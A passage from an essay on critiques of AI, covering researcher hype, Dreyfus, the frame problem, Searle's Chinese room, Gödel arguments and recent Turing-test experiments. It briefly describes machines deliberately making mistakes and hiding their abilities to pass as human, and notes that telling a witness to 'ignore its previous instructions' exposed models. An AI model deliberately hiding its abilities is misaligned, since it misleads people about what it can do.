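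In a review of that book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that the Japanese were now promising roughly what Simon and Newell had described as nearly finished a quarter of a century earlier. In 1982, the AI researcher Patrick Winston also complained of being "whipsawed" by this history.

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, gives more direct evidence about motives. The thesis belongs to the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology's future affect the funding and work it gets now. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funds. They also said that hype could damage their research, because people came to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. The sample is small and comes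 from one country, and a slight exaggeration in a grant proposal is much milder than predicting human-level AI by 1980. But people rarely admit such things about themselves, which makes the admission more believable.

Newspapers and magazines were also selective about what they covered. Their 2005 reports on Jeff Hawkins's company made modeling the brain sound like a new idea, although Kassan noted that thousands of research papers on it were already online. Kassan thought they ran the story because Hawkins had invented the PalmPilot. An unknown researcher with the same plan but no predicted date would probably have got no coverage.

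Competition can produce broken promises even when everybody is honest. Suppose five groups apply for one grant to build a machine that will really take 30 years. They sincerely estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, so their average is correct. The agency gives the grant to the group that said 10, and reporters interview its leader. A decade later everyone remembers a broken promise, because the other four estimates were never publicized.

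Some critics suspected lying. A 1968 draft by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter called "Liars?" with a section on whether Simon had hidden the field's unexpected difficulties. It seems more likely that Simon was sincerely wrong, since he put dates on his predictions and signed his name to them, which someone trying to deceive people would probably avoid.

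### What a motive to exaggerate can show

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor made a modern version of the accusation in a blog post, "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that forecasts of imminent human-level AI attract money and attention, so people have reasons to make them or go along with them that are unrelated to whether they are true. She cited Dreyfus's 1965 report as a precedent. One reader replied that Dreyfus was a poor example, because he had gone beyond criticizing the algorithms of 1965 and claimed that digital computers could never manage some kinds of thinking, and because he hadn't expected clever search and faster machines to produce a chess champion. Another reader thought Dreyfus had meant only the methods of the day. The exchange soon moved from who benefits from a forecast to the better question of whether the forecaster was right.

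Suppose a roofer who wants the job tells a homeowner that the house needs a new roof. The owner is right to be suspicious. But if a third of the roofs in town need replacing, and this roofer says the same thing at every house, the chance that this roof needs replacing is still one in three. The roofer's opinion carries no information, so the owner should ignore it and inspect the roof.

A promise from a researcher who needs a grant may be very weak evidence for a claim, but it isn't evidence against the claim. Lakatos made a similar point when he said that a theory's scientific value is "independent of the human mind which creates it". Critics also have books to sell and reputations to protect, and those interests don't refute their arguments.

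Simon and Newell's 1958 chess prediction, which appears in Garvey's own history, is a good example. They had as much reason as anyone to talk up chess computers, so a skeptic would have done well to ignore their date. But concluding that no computer would ever be champion would have been a mistake, as the events of 1997 showed.

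## Did symbolic AI rest on false assumptions about the mind?

Hubert Dreyfus first set out his explanation for the failures of symbolic AI in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and he was still improving it in the 1992 edition of his book. Dreyfus thought that most human understanding doesn't consist of separate facts and explicit rules, and that researchers had unknowingly assumed it did. He got the idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein rather than from studying programs. In 1992 he described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail.

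### The four assumptions

Dreyfus asked why researchers stayed confident while their programs stalled. He answered that they treated four assumptions as axioms, although each was only a hypothesis.

The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, works through on/off switches as a computer does, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus pointed out that the brain may instead use the rate of firing, which can vary continuously. If 40 pulses a second mean something slightly different from 41, then no single pulse stands for anything. He was probably right, but this did little to weaken symbolic AI, because Newell and Simon had already written that they assumed only that brains and computers could both manipulate symbols, not that they had similar hardware.

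The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules as a program does, even when people don't notice. Newell and Simon's evidence came from people who thought aloud while solving problems. They reported that their program explained one person's behavior completely, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asked readers to imagine Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. The comparison is a little harsh, since psychologists rarely find laws as exact as Galileo's. Dreyfus had a better objection to the idea that the brain must be calculating because a scientist would have to calculate to get the same result. He pointed out that planets move in accordance with differential equations without solving them.

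Someone who accepts all this can still hold the epistemological assumption, which is that rules can describe any orderly behavior and that a machine can reproduce the behavior by following them, whether or not people do. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves, each with a sharpness inversely proportional to the square of the speed. No cyclist thinks about this, but an engineer might well build it into a robot. Dreyfus doubted that the same approach would work for language. If someone in a conversation about promising authors said "The idea is in the pen", the listeners would find this odd but understand it. A machine with rules about which objects fit into which pens would be stuck. A programmer could add a rule for odd expressions, but people could break that rule too and still be understood.

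The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligence consists of independent facts that mean the same in every situation. Dreyfus called it the deepest of the four, because a program's rules need such facts to work on. Minsky had guessed that common sense takes about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" and a very great intelligence a million, and told doubtful readers to multiply by ten. Cyc eventually held three times that many assertions, with disappointing results. John McCarthy wanted to treat "I am at home" as a fact about the physical state of the world. Dreyfus replied that people in their own backyards are at home without being in the house, and that someone who has bought a house but not yet moved the furniture in can be inside it without being at home.

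This example shows that being at home is more complicated than McCarthy thought. McCarthy could have answered by adding facts about ownership and furniture, so Dreyfus needed further arguments to show that such additions would never be enough.

### The argument from skill

Dreyfus believed that common sense is mostly know-how, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger. For years he had no good reply to researchers who said a programmer could write know-how down as facts and rules. As Dreyfus tells it, his brother Stuart supplied the reply by describing how people improve at a skill.

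A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as the total value of each side's pieces. With some experience, the player notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks at the board with that goal in mind. A proficient player sees almost at once that White has to attack on the king's side, but may still have to work out how. The right move usually just occurs to a grandmaster. The brothers saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules play any part in this last stage.

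Edward Feigenbaum, an advocate of expert systems, argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus said this was like claiming that everyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides with invisible ones. If Dreyfus was right, expert systems had a serious problem, because an engineer who asked specialists for their rules would get a beginner's rules.

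Dreyfus thought adults are experts at everyday life in the same way. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had studied a society in which people exchange gifts. Anyone there who immediately returns an identical gift has in effect refused the first one. The return gift has to be different and come later, and people who grew up with the custom know how much later without working it out. They can also recognize a new kind of gift as exactly right, although no rule covers it.

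The argument is weak because it describes how expertise feels. Papert had warned against this sort of evidence in 1968, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. A grandmaster's brain might likewise apply thousands of rules without the grandmaster noticing. The joke about training wheels works because anyone can see that a bicycle has none, but nobody could look into a brain and check for rules.

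Newell and Simon could also ask how the mind works if not by manipulating symbols. *Mind Over Machine*, the 1986 book by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, each paired with a response that had worked. Hubert Dreyfus later admitted that this was vague and implausible, and that nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain.

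Neural networks gave him a much better answer. A network called NETtalk learned to read English text aloud from several pages of examples, which paired strings of seven characters with the correct pronunciation of the middle one. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training its speech was easy for a native speaker to understand. Researchers then retrained it from different starting weights and found no consistent internal features across the successful versions. NETtalk shows that a machine can acquire a skill without being given the rules, and apparently without working out a single theory of the subject for itself, though it doesn't prove that people learn to read this way.

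### What is "it"?

The common-sense knowledge problem is the difficulty of giving a machine everyday background understanding and having it use the relevant part at the right moment. Dreyfus took an example from Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, who had used it to show how much a program would need to know:

"Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it."

Grammatically, "it" could mean either the dog or the window. Lenat pointed out that the meaning can change if Mary does something else, and a system of facts and rules would need different knowledge in each case.

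| Second sentence | Usual meaning of "it" | Knowledge that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted it. | The dog | People keep dogs as pets. Shops put things they sell in their windows. Few passers-by want the window itself. |
| She smashed it. | The window | Glass shatters when someone hits it. Living dogs don't shatter. |
| She pressed her nose up against it. | The window | The dog is behind the glass. People move closer to see better. The glass stops them, and the nose gets there first. |

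All of these answers have exceptions. If the dog is a china ornament, Mary may have smashed the dog. If she is choosing stained glass for her front door and one panel shows a dog, she may well want the window. A programmer could write a rule to handle any single exception.

The harder part is finding the right facts in time. A system with a million facts can form about 500 billion pairs of them, so it can't try them all. Limiting it to facts about dogs, windows and wanting would still leave irrelevant ones, such as that dogs descend from wolves and shouldn't eat chocolate. A rule that picks out facts about what people do with dogs would help with "wanted", but not with "smashed", where the system needs to know what things are made of. It therefore needs another rule for choosing between these rules, depending on the kind of situation. But to identify the kind of situation, the system has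 to work out which of its features matter, which is again the problem of finding the relevant facts.

Dreyfus called this a regress and thought that no further layer of rules could end it. At a party, people's clothes may be relevant and the number of insects in the room usually isn't, but a machine could know this only if it had already recognized the event as a party. Even knowing the sizes of objects doesn't always settle what a sentence means. At home, "The box is in the pen" refers to a playpen, but Dreyfus suggested that if someone whispered it in a James Bond film, it might well mean a writing pen.

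He also told a story about a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. The manager sends in a substitute batter, who hits a home run and wins the game. The team's owner is angry anyway, because the substitute has a lower average than the batter he replaced. The manager says the substitute's average is higher in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that it is lower against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. All these statistics are correct, and adding more wouldn't tell the manager which to use.

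Dreyfus thought that people understand the sentences about Mary by imagining themselves in front of the shop. They know what it is like to want a puppy, and how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Lenat's answer was to describe emotion and movement in enough detail for a program to reason about them. In a television program that contrasted the two men's views, Lenat's side cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body and feelings, and was an expert at talking with people. That is true, but her case shows that someone can acquire common sense without much of the bodily experience he considered important.

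People don't get lost in an endless series of rules, so something must stop the regress. Dreyfus argued that we never have to work out what situation we are in from outside it, because we carry over a sense of what mattered a moment ago. A program could carry information over too, but he asked how it would get its first situation. He considered whether babies might start with a few built-in responses, to smiles for instance, and learn the rest. He wrote that giving a computer similar responses and letting it learn "might be a way out", though nobody in AI was trying it and he couldn't see how fixed responses would become flexible. This conceded more than he made it sound, because the regress is a good argument against writing all the rules in advance but doesn't rule out a machine that learns what is relevant.

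### The frame problem

AI researchers found a narrower version of the difficulty on their own. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem. When a robot paints a block, the block changes color, but neither it nor anything else moves. A program that reasons by strict logic can't infer this without being given explicit statements. With 50 possible actions and 100 properties that might change, a programmer would have to consider 5,000 combinations, and most of the resulting statements would only record that an action doesn't change a property.

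The obvious solution is a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this could go wrong even in a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Anyone would conclude that Fred dies. But the usual logical versions of the default rule equally allowed the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. Each conclusion involves one exception to the default, either Fred ceasing to be alive or the gun ceasing to be loaded, so the logic gave no basis for preferring the sensible one.

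Logicians later found good solutions to problems of this kind. But philosophers had begun to use "frame problem" for the much broader question of how a mind knows which of its beliefs a new event affects. The logicians' solutions don't answer that question, because the programmer still has to decide in advance which properties and actions the program will consider.

### Papert's reply

Papert's 1968 memo was the most detailed early answer to Dreyfus, and it was extremely rude. He accused Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy" of declaring a procedure impossible just because one can't think how to carry it out.

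Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. The memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* compares this with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. In each equation, finding x requires y and finding y requires x, but schoolchildren can use the two together to find that x is 100 and y is 1. The example shows that two things can depend on each other without making a problem unsolvable, though it doesn't show how to understand English, since words don't come with equations.

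Dreyfus had also claimed that a computer couldn't see an outline drawing of a transparent cube first as facing one way and then the other. Papert answered that an existing program by Adolfo Guzman, which identified the separate solid objects in a line drawing, could do this with trivial changes.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus argued that someone betting on a horse race might need to know that a horse was allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey had just quarreled with the owner. He concluded that a machine that left out such possibilities would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people leave them out too, and often lose their money.

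Papert was only half right about searching through large numbers of facts. He complained that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to read a whole telephone directory to find one number. A program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the list. But this works only if the program has been given the name to find, and in the example of Mary and the dog, nobody has told it what to look up. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and that almost nothing was known about how fast a computer could find the closest match to an item in a long list.

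Papert also asked whether a program played chess badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". Nobody could answer that in 1968, and the programs Dreyfus had criticized were tiny. Papert thought intelligence comes from having a lot of knowledge and ways of using it. Lenat later tested a version of this idea with Cyc, and the results favored Dreyfus.

Dreyfus and Papert must have kept talking, because Dreyfus's acknowledgments in the 1972 edition list Papert among the people without whose help the book would have been "easier to dismiss".

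### The chess game of 1967

Dreyfus wrote in the 1965 report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he liked to tell how a ten-year-old had beaten a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. The New Yorker repeated the story. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment.

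Dreyfus protested that the sentence described the programs of 1965 and wasn't a prediction. He was right, so it isn't evidence that he said no computer would ever play decent chess. But in the same report, he did make a prediction that covered chess. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and wrote, as quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that "significant developments" in two of them, including the one that contained chess, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

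Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital computer and, by Papert's account, played creditable tournament chess. Papert argued that Dreyfus had to either admit that the program was a significant development, in which case his method had misled him, or deny it. If he denied it, he was predicting only that machines wouldn't play like champions, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence weren't deluding themselves. By 1972 Dreyfus had retreated somewhat, calling the area that included chess "partially programmable" and saying that only experience would show how far programs could go in it.

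### A concession from inside the field

Drew McDermott wrote in 1976, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". But he also spent years trying to write down common sense in formal logic, a project Dreyfus thought hopeless. In the late 1970s Hayes had called for an all-out effort to do this, starting with everyday physics such as how liquids behave, and McDermott was one of the researchers who took it up.

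In "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987, McDermott concluded that the effort had made little progress because its supporters had assumed that much of everyday thinking is deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. McDermott no longer believed this. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained hasn't deduced it, because a burst pipe could also explain the water. Planning a trip isn't deduction either. Researchers had tried to extend logic to cover such cases, but McDermott's own work on the story about Fred had shown that this could go badly wrong.

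This concession is important because it came from someone who knew the technical work thoroughly and had wanted it to succeed. Dreyfus had been saying since the 1960s that people don't reach everyday conclusions by deducing them from a store of facts. But McDermott conceded less than Dreyfus wanted. He advised researchers to go back to writing programs, without demanding that logic justify every step. He didn't conclude that common sense couldn't be achieved with symbols, let alone that computers couldn't achieve it.

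### Rules or computers?

Dreyfus claimed that facts and rules about the world can't produce human intelligence, and also that digital computers can't. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because a computer running a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about things in the world such as dogs or windows.

Dreyfus made the stronger claim in a 1967 article, quoted in Papert's memo, that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". He never thought that intelligence needed a soul or that only nature could produce it. The question that interested him was whether a digital computer could. In the preface to the 1972 edition, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if they used parts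 sufficiently like those of a human being.

The 1972 edition gives a less definite answer than its title suggests. Dreyfus still called riddles and the translation of ordinary language "totally intractable" for digital computers, but he accepted that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical device, including the nervous system. One of his two replies was that such a machine would be solving equations about chemistry rather than reasoning about the world, so it wouldn't vindicate Minsky or Simon. This is a fair criticism of symbolic AI, but it gives no reason to think the machine would behave less intelligently than a person.

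He also replied that the laws of physics might forbid the simulation. He cited a calculation by the physicist Hans Bremermann that no system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as large as the Earth could have processed about 10⁹³ bits since the planet formed. This limit rules out playing chess by checking every possible game, since there are around 10¹²⁰ of them, but it doesn't come close to ruling out a simulation of the brain's neurons, which exchange perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second. It could matter only if the simulation had to follow the brain in vastly more detail than the signals between neurons.

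By 1992 Dreyfus had mostly dropped the stronger claim. He welcomed neural networks that ran on ordinary digital computers as a real alternative to symbolic AI, though he doubted they would succeed either. He still maintained that researchers had no good reason to expect facts and rules to be enough.

In 2016 Muehlhauser called Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the field's early years. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he couldn't be confident. A reader completely persuaded by Dreyfus's 1965 report would have been right to doubt that researchers could write common sense down as rules. But that reader would also have expected no significant progress in chess on a digital computer, and would have had to abandon that view within two years.

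## Can a machine that only runs a program think, and how would we know?

Dreyfus mostly argued about what computers could do, but other critics argued that no program could think, whatever it did. John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese text, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes back the symbols they specify. The batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he passes back are answers to the questions, but he doesn't know any of this. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

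The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. He understands the English but not the Chinese, so he could correctly report in Chinese that a man didn't eat his hamburger without knowing that the story involved food.

Searle's argument can be set out in steps:

1. A program consists of formal rules, which tell a machine what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
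2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce understanding.
4. Human brains do produce understanding.
5. So they don't do it just by running a program, and a machine that understood would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle said that a machine could "obviously" think, because people are machines of a kind. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that one with a different chemistry might, so he didn't limit minds to living things.

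### Could something other than Searle understand Chinese?

Many of Searle's opponents agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

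This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does. But a laptop can run a program that imitates an old game console, and the imitation console can freeze while the laptop works perfectly, even though the console is only something the laptop is doing. So what is true of the laptop needn't be true of the console, and a system inside Searle might likewise understand things that he doesn't, though the example doesn't show that it would. Searle reasonably complains that his opponents' only grounds for believing the system understands are that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

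Intuitions about the room are also hard to trust, because nobody can picture it properly. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and does roughly two steps of arithmetic per weight for every token it produces. A person doing one step a second would need more than 25,000 years to produce one token. A man flipping through a rulebook is a poor picture of such a process, though Searle could reply that speed has nothing to do with understanding, and he may be right.

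The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could follow rules for those as well, without knowing that some of the symbols he sent out were moving the robot's leg.

According to the brain-simulator reply, a program would understand Chinese if it copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so copying the pattern of the signals must leave out whatever the brain does to produce understanding.

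In the same issue of the journal, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that sent exactly the same signals. The patient would keep talking as before. On Searle's view, if the chips lacked the brain's causal powers, the patient would at some point stop meaning anything, and nobody would notice, perhaps not even the patient. That is very hard to believe, but so is the idea that a set of water pipes could think. Neither side has a proof, and nobody has identified the causal powers that Searle says a machine would need.

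### Halpern's sine table

Mark Halpern agrees with Searle's conclusion but thinks the locked room is a distraction. In The New Atlantis, he suggests a simpler case. Suppose someone has just produced the first table of sines, and one man secretly owns the only copy. Customers ask him for the sine of 40 degrees, get it immediately, and take him for a brilliant mathematician, but he is only looking up results that other people worked out. Halpern thinks whoever wrote the Chinese rulebook had likewise finished all the thinking before the room opened. He would even let his opponents say that "the system" understands Chinese, as long as they count everyone whose work went into it, back to the Babylonians.

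In a later essay, Halpern compares people who believe in thinking computers to city children who suppose that food originates at the supermarket.

The comparison fits a table of stored answers but fits most programs less well. If a person asking a 20-word question has ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible questions. Someone writing one answer a second would need about three trillion years to finish, so nobody could have thought of all the answers in advance. Halpern can reply that programmers store a method instead, like the formula a calculator uses to work out sines, and this is a fair description of expert systems.

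But in 2017 DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess and had it play against itself. Within a day it was beating one of the strongest chess programs. Its makers had stored a method of learning, but not the chess strategy it learned. Halpern's account fits language models somewhat better, since they learn from what people have written. By 2026, though, language models had also found proofs that no mathematician had found.

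Halpern did consider machine learning, and predicted that once investigators find out what a trained network is responding to, people will see it as just more software. But neuroscientists may one day explain exactly how a brain recognizes a cat, and that wouldn't mean people don't think.

### Gödel's theorem

Other critics hoped to settle the question with mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "These rules can't prove this statement." If the rules could prove it, they would contradict themselves. So if the rules are consistent, they can't prove the statement, which means it is true. Gödel's method works for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic.

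Mortimer Taube, an information scientist, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas both used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against thinking machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. The usual argument is that a computer follows formal rules, so for any computer there is a truth that it can't prove but a person can see, and human minds must therefore do something that no program does.

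Gödel's reasoning shows only that the Gödel statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person must also know that the rules are consistent, which can be very hard to tell. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building a system of logic for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction. If the human mind runs on rules, they are presumably far more complicated than Frege's, and people often contradict themselves. Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent, so nobody can claim to know that the Gödel statement for their own mind is true.

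If this argument worked, it would limit what machines can do, unlike Searle's, because proving a theorem is observable behavior. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) finds no generally accepted argument, logical or otherwise, that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, with the possible exception of conscious experience.

### The Turing test and Halpern's objections

Even if a machine could think, people would need a way to tell. Turing started from a parlor game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, his criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the original game. The figures of five minutes and 70 percent, often quoted as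 the pass mark, come from his separate forecast for the year 2000.

In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. The error was probably deliberate, since Turing wrote elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game should make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. So even in 1950, a machine had to hide some of its abilities to pass the test.

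Halpern objects that Turing never argued for his main premise, which is that a machine thinks if it can fool some unspecified number of judges for some unspecified time. Turing's defenders say that we judge other people by their answers too. Halpern replies that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight, and that if one of them talks nonsense, we suppose they are drunk or ill.

He is right about everyday life, but assuming that other humans can think doesn't help us judge anything that isn't human. If visitors from another planet landed and asked sensible questions about our bridges, most people would judge by what the visitors said and did that they could think, without waiting for a biologist's report. Searle replied to a similar point that he wasn't asking how we know that others have minds, only what we attribute to them when we say they do. The distinction is fair, but it leaves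 people without a way to test whether a particular machine can think.

### The 1991 Loebner contest

Halpern also doubted the judges, and he drew on the first contest for Hugh Loebner's prize to support this. By his account, ten judges from the Boston area, none with extensive computer training, talked to eight terminals, six run by programs and two by people. Each program or person had fourteen minutes to persuade the judges that they were talking to a human, on an assigned topic such as dry martinis or Burgundy wine.

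The winning program, whose topic was "Whimsical Conversation", convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. It mostly inserted pieces of what the judge had typed into stock replies. When one judge misspelled "tough" as "topugh", the program repeated the misspelling, and the judge apologized for making so many typos.

Three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a machine. Several thought she knew too much to be a person. When asked whether she was familiar with Hamlet, she described him as a college kid whose mother had married his father's murderer, and added, "You might say so." Two judges rated her less human than a program that gave the reply "It came from forest fires in West Virginia" at least six times, regardless of what they had said to it.

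Halpern thought that a competent judge could expose any program by insisting on replies to the ideas in a question and penalizing replies that repeated its key words. That would have worked in 1991, but it would do little against a large language model, which can easily rephrase an idea. The contest's organizer, Robert Epstein, predicted in 1993 that "the computers will get better each year". In 2006 Halpern said, correctly at the time, that later contests had proved Epstein wrong.

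### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first made public in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after up to five minutes had to say which was the person. In total, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games.

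A program indistinguishable from a person would win half the time. The researchers gave some of the language models only background, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also told others to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later ran a separate experiment with 15-minute games.

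| Program | Told to play a character? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person almost three times out of four when it had a character to play. Students were slightly better than online players at identifying the human, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69 percent of games.

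*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdict was right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This is very close to guessing, though the sample is small.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus argues that the 2025 version of Jones and Bergen's study was too easy a test. He says that fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is nothing like fooling a trained judge for hours. The 15-minute games only partly address his objection. Jones and Bergen also found no sign that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but they didn't recruit experts, and they agree that games lasting hours might turn out differently.

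Marcus also complains that the models needed coaching and that, without it, ELIZA beat ChatGPT. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of its 125, which is roughly a tie. But even a tie with a 1960s chatbot is embarrassing. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind. That's true, though the models already knew they were in a Turing test and mostly failed to work out on their own how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen himself says they may be worse at figuring this out than at doing it.

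Marcus's main objection is that the test measures human gullibility, not intelligence. The conversations partly support him. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so Clay would still have risked being taken for a machine. But gullibility alone can't explain a score of 73 percent, because interrogators who believed anything would have believed the real person too, and the two would have scored about the same.

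Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which in 1950 seemed much the same as intelligence. This seems right, because a machine now has to hide most of what it knows to pass. Passing is therefore evidence of skill at imitating people in conversation, but fairly poor evidence about anything else.

### "Just another computer system"

Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports on an October 2025 meeting in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. The speakers agreed that it was time to retire the test because people are too easily fooled. Marcus had said much the same in 2014, after a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled some judges, so his view, at least, was not a reaction to machines having just started to pass. He also cites two AI researchers who wrote in 1995 that passing the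 test wasn't a sensible goal.

AI researchers have long complained that their successes stop counting as AI. Martha Pollack, who edited one of the field's main journals, told Wired that once researchers solve a problem, "we come to view it as just another computer system". Halpern agrees that this happens and thinks it should. He adapts Arthur C. Clarke's remark about magic and advanced technology: "Any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology."

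Critics make the opposite complaint, that AI researchers set the standard for intelligence too low. Herbert Simon proposed calling an act intelligent if people would call it intelligent when a human being did it. Halpern objects that this would cover any tool that does something moderately complicated. For example, a pocket calculator can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, and a person who could do that would seem extremely clever. In 1987 the computer scientist Peter Wegner went further and recommended saying that computers understand because this was a more exciting starting point for research, which is not evidence that they do.

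Both complaints are sometimes justified. People learned something about chess when Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else, and it was sensible to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. But someone who names a task as the real test, then names a different one as soon as a machine succeeds, isn't learning anything. The remedy is to write down the tasks in advance, and to record whether the machine did them separately from whether anyone thinks it understood them.

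Searle's and Halpern's arguments are about whether a machine understands its work, so they give no reason to predict that it will fail at any of the many tasks human-level AI would require. Searle assumed from the start that the answers coming out of the Chinese room were perfect, and Halpern insists that a computer can do everything people know how to order it to do.

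## Does AI need a theory of intelligence before it can succeed?

Peter Kassan's complaint that nobody knows what to build is about whether anyone can make a capable machine without first knowing what intelligence is, a question largely separate from whether machines can understand anything. In 2006 he wrote that even with unlimited computing power, "we wouldn't know what to do with it", because nobody had the programs. Some AI researchers share the worry. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies to AI William James's 1892 description of psychology as "only the hope of a science".

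### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers keep underestimating the problem because of four mistaken beliefs about intelligence.

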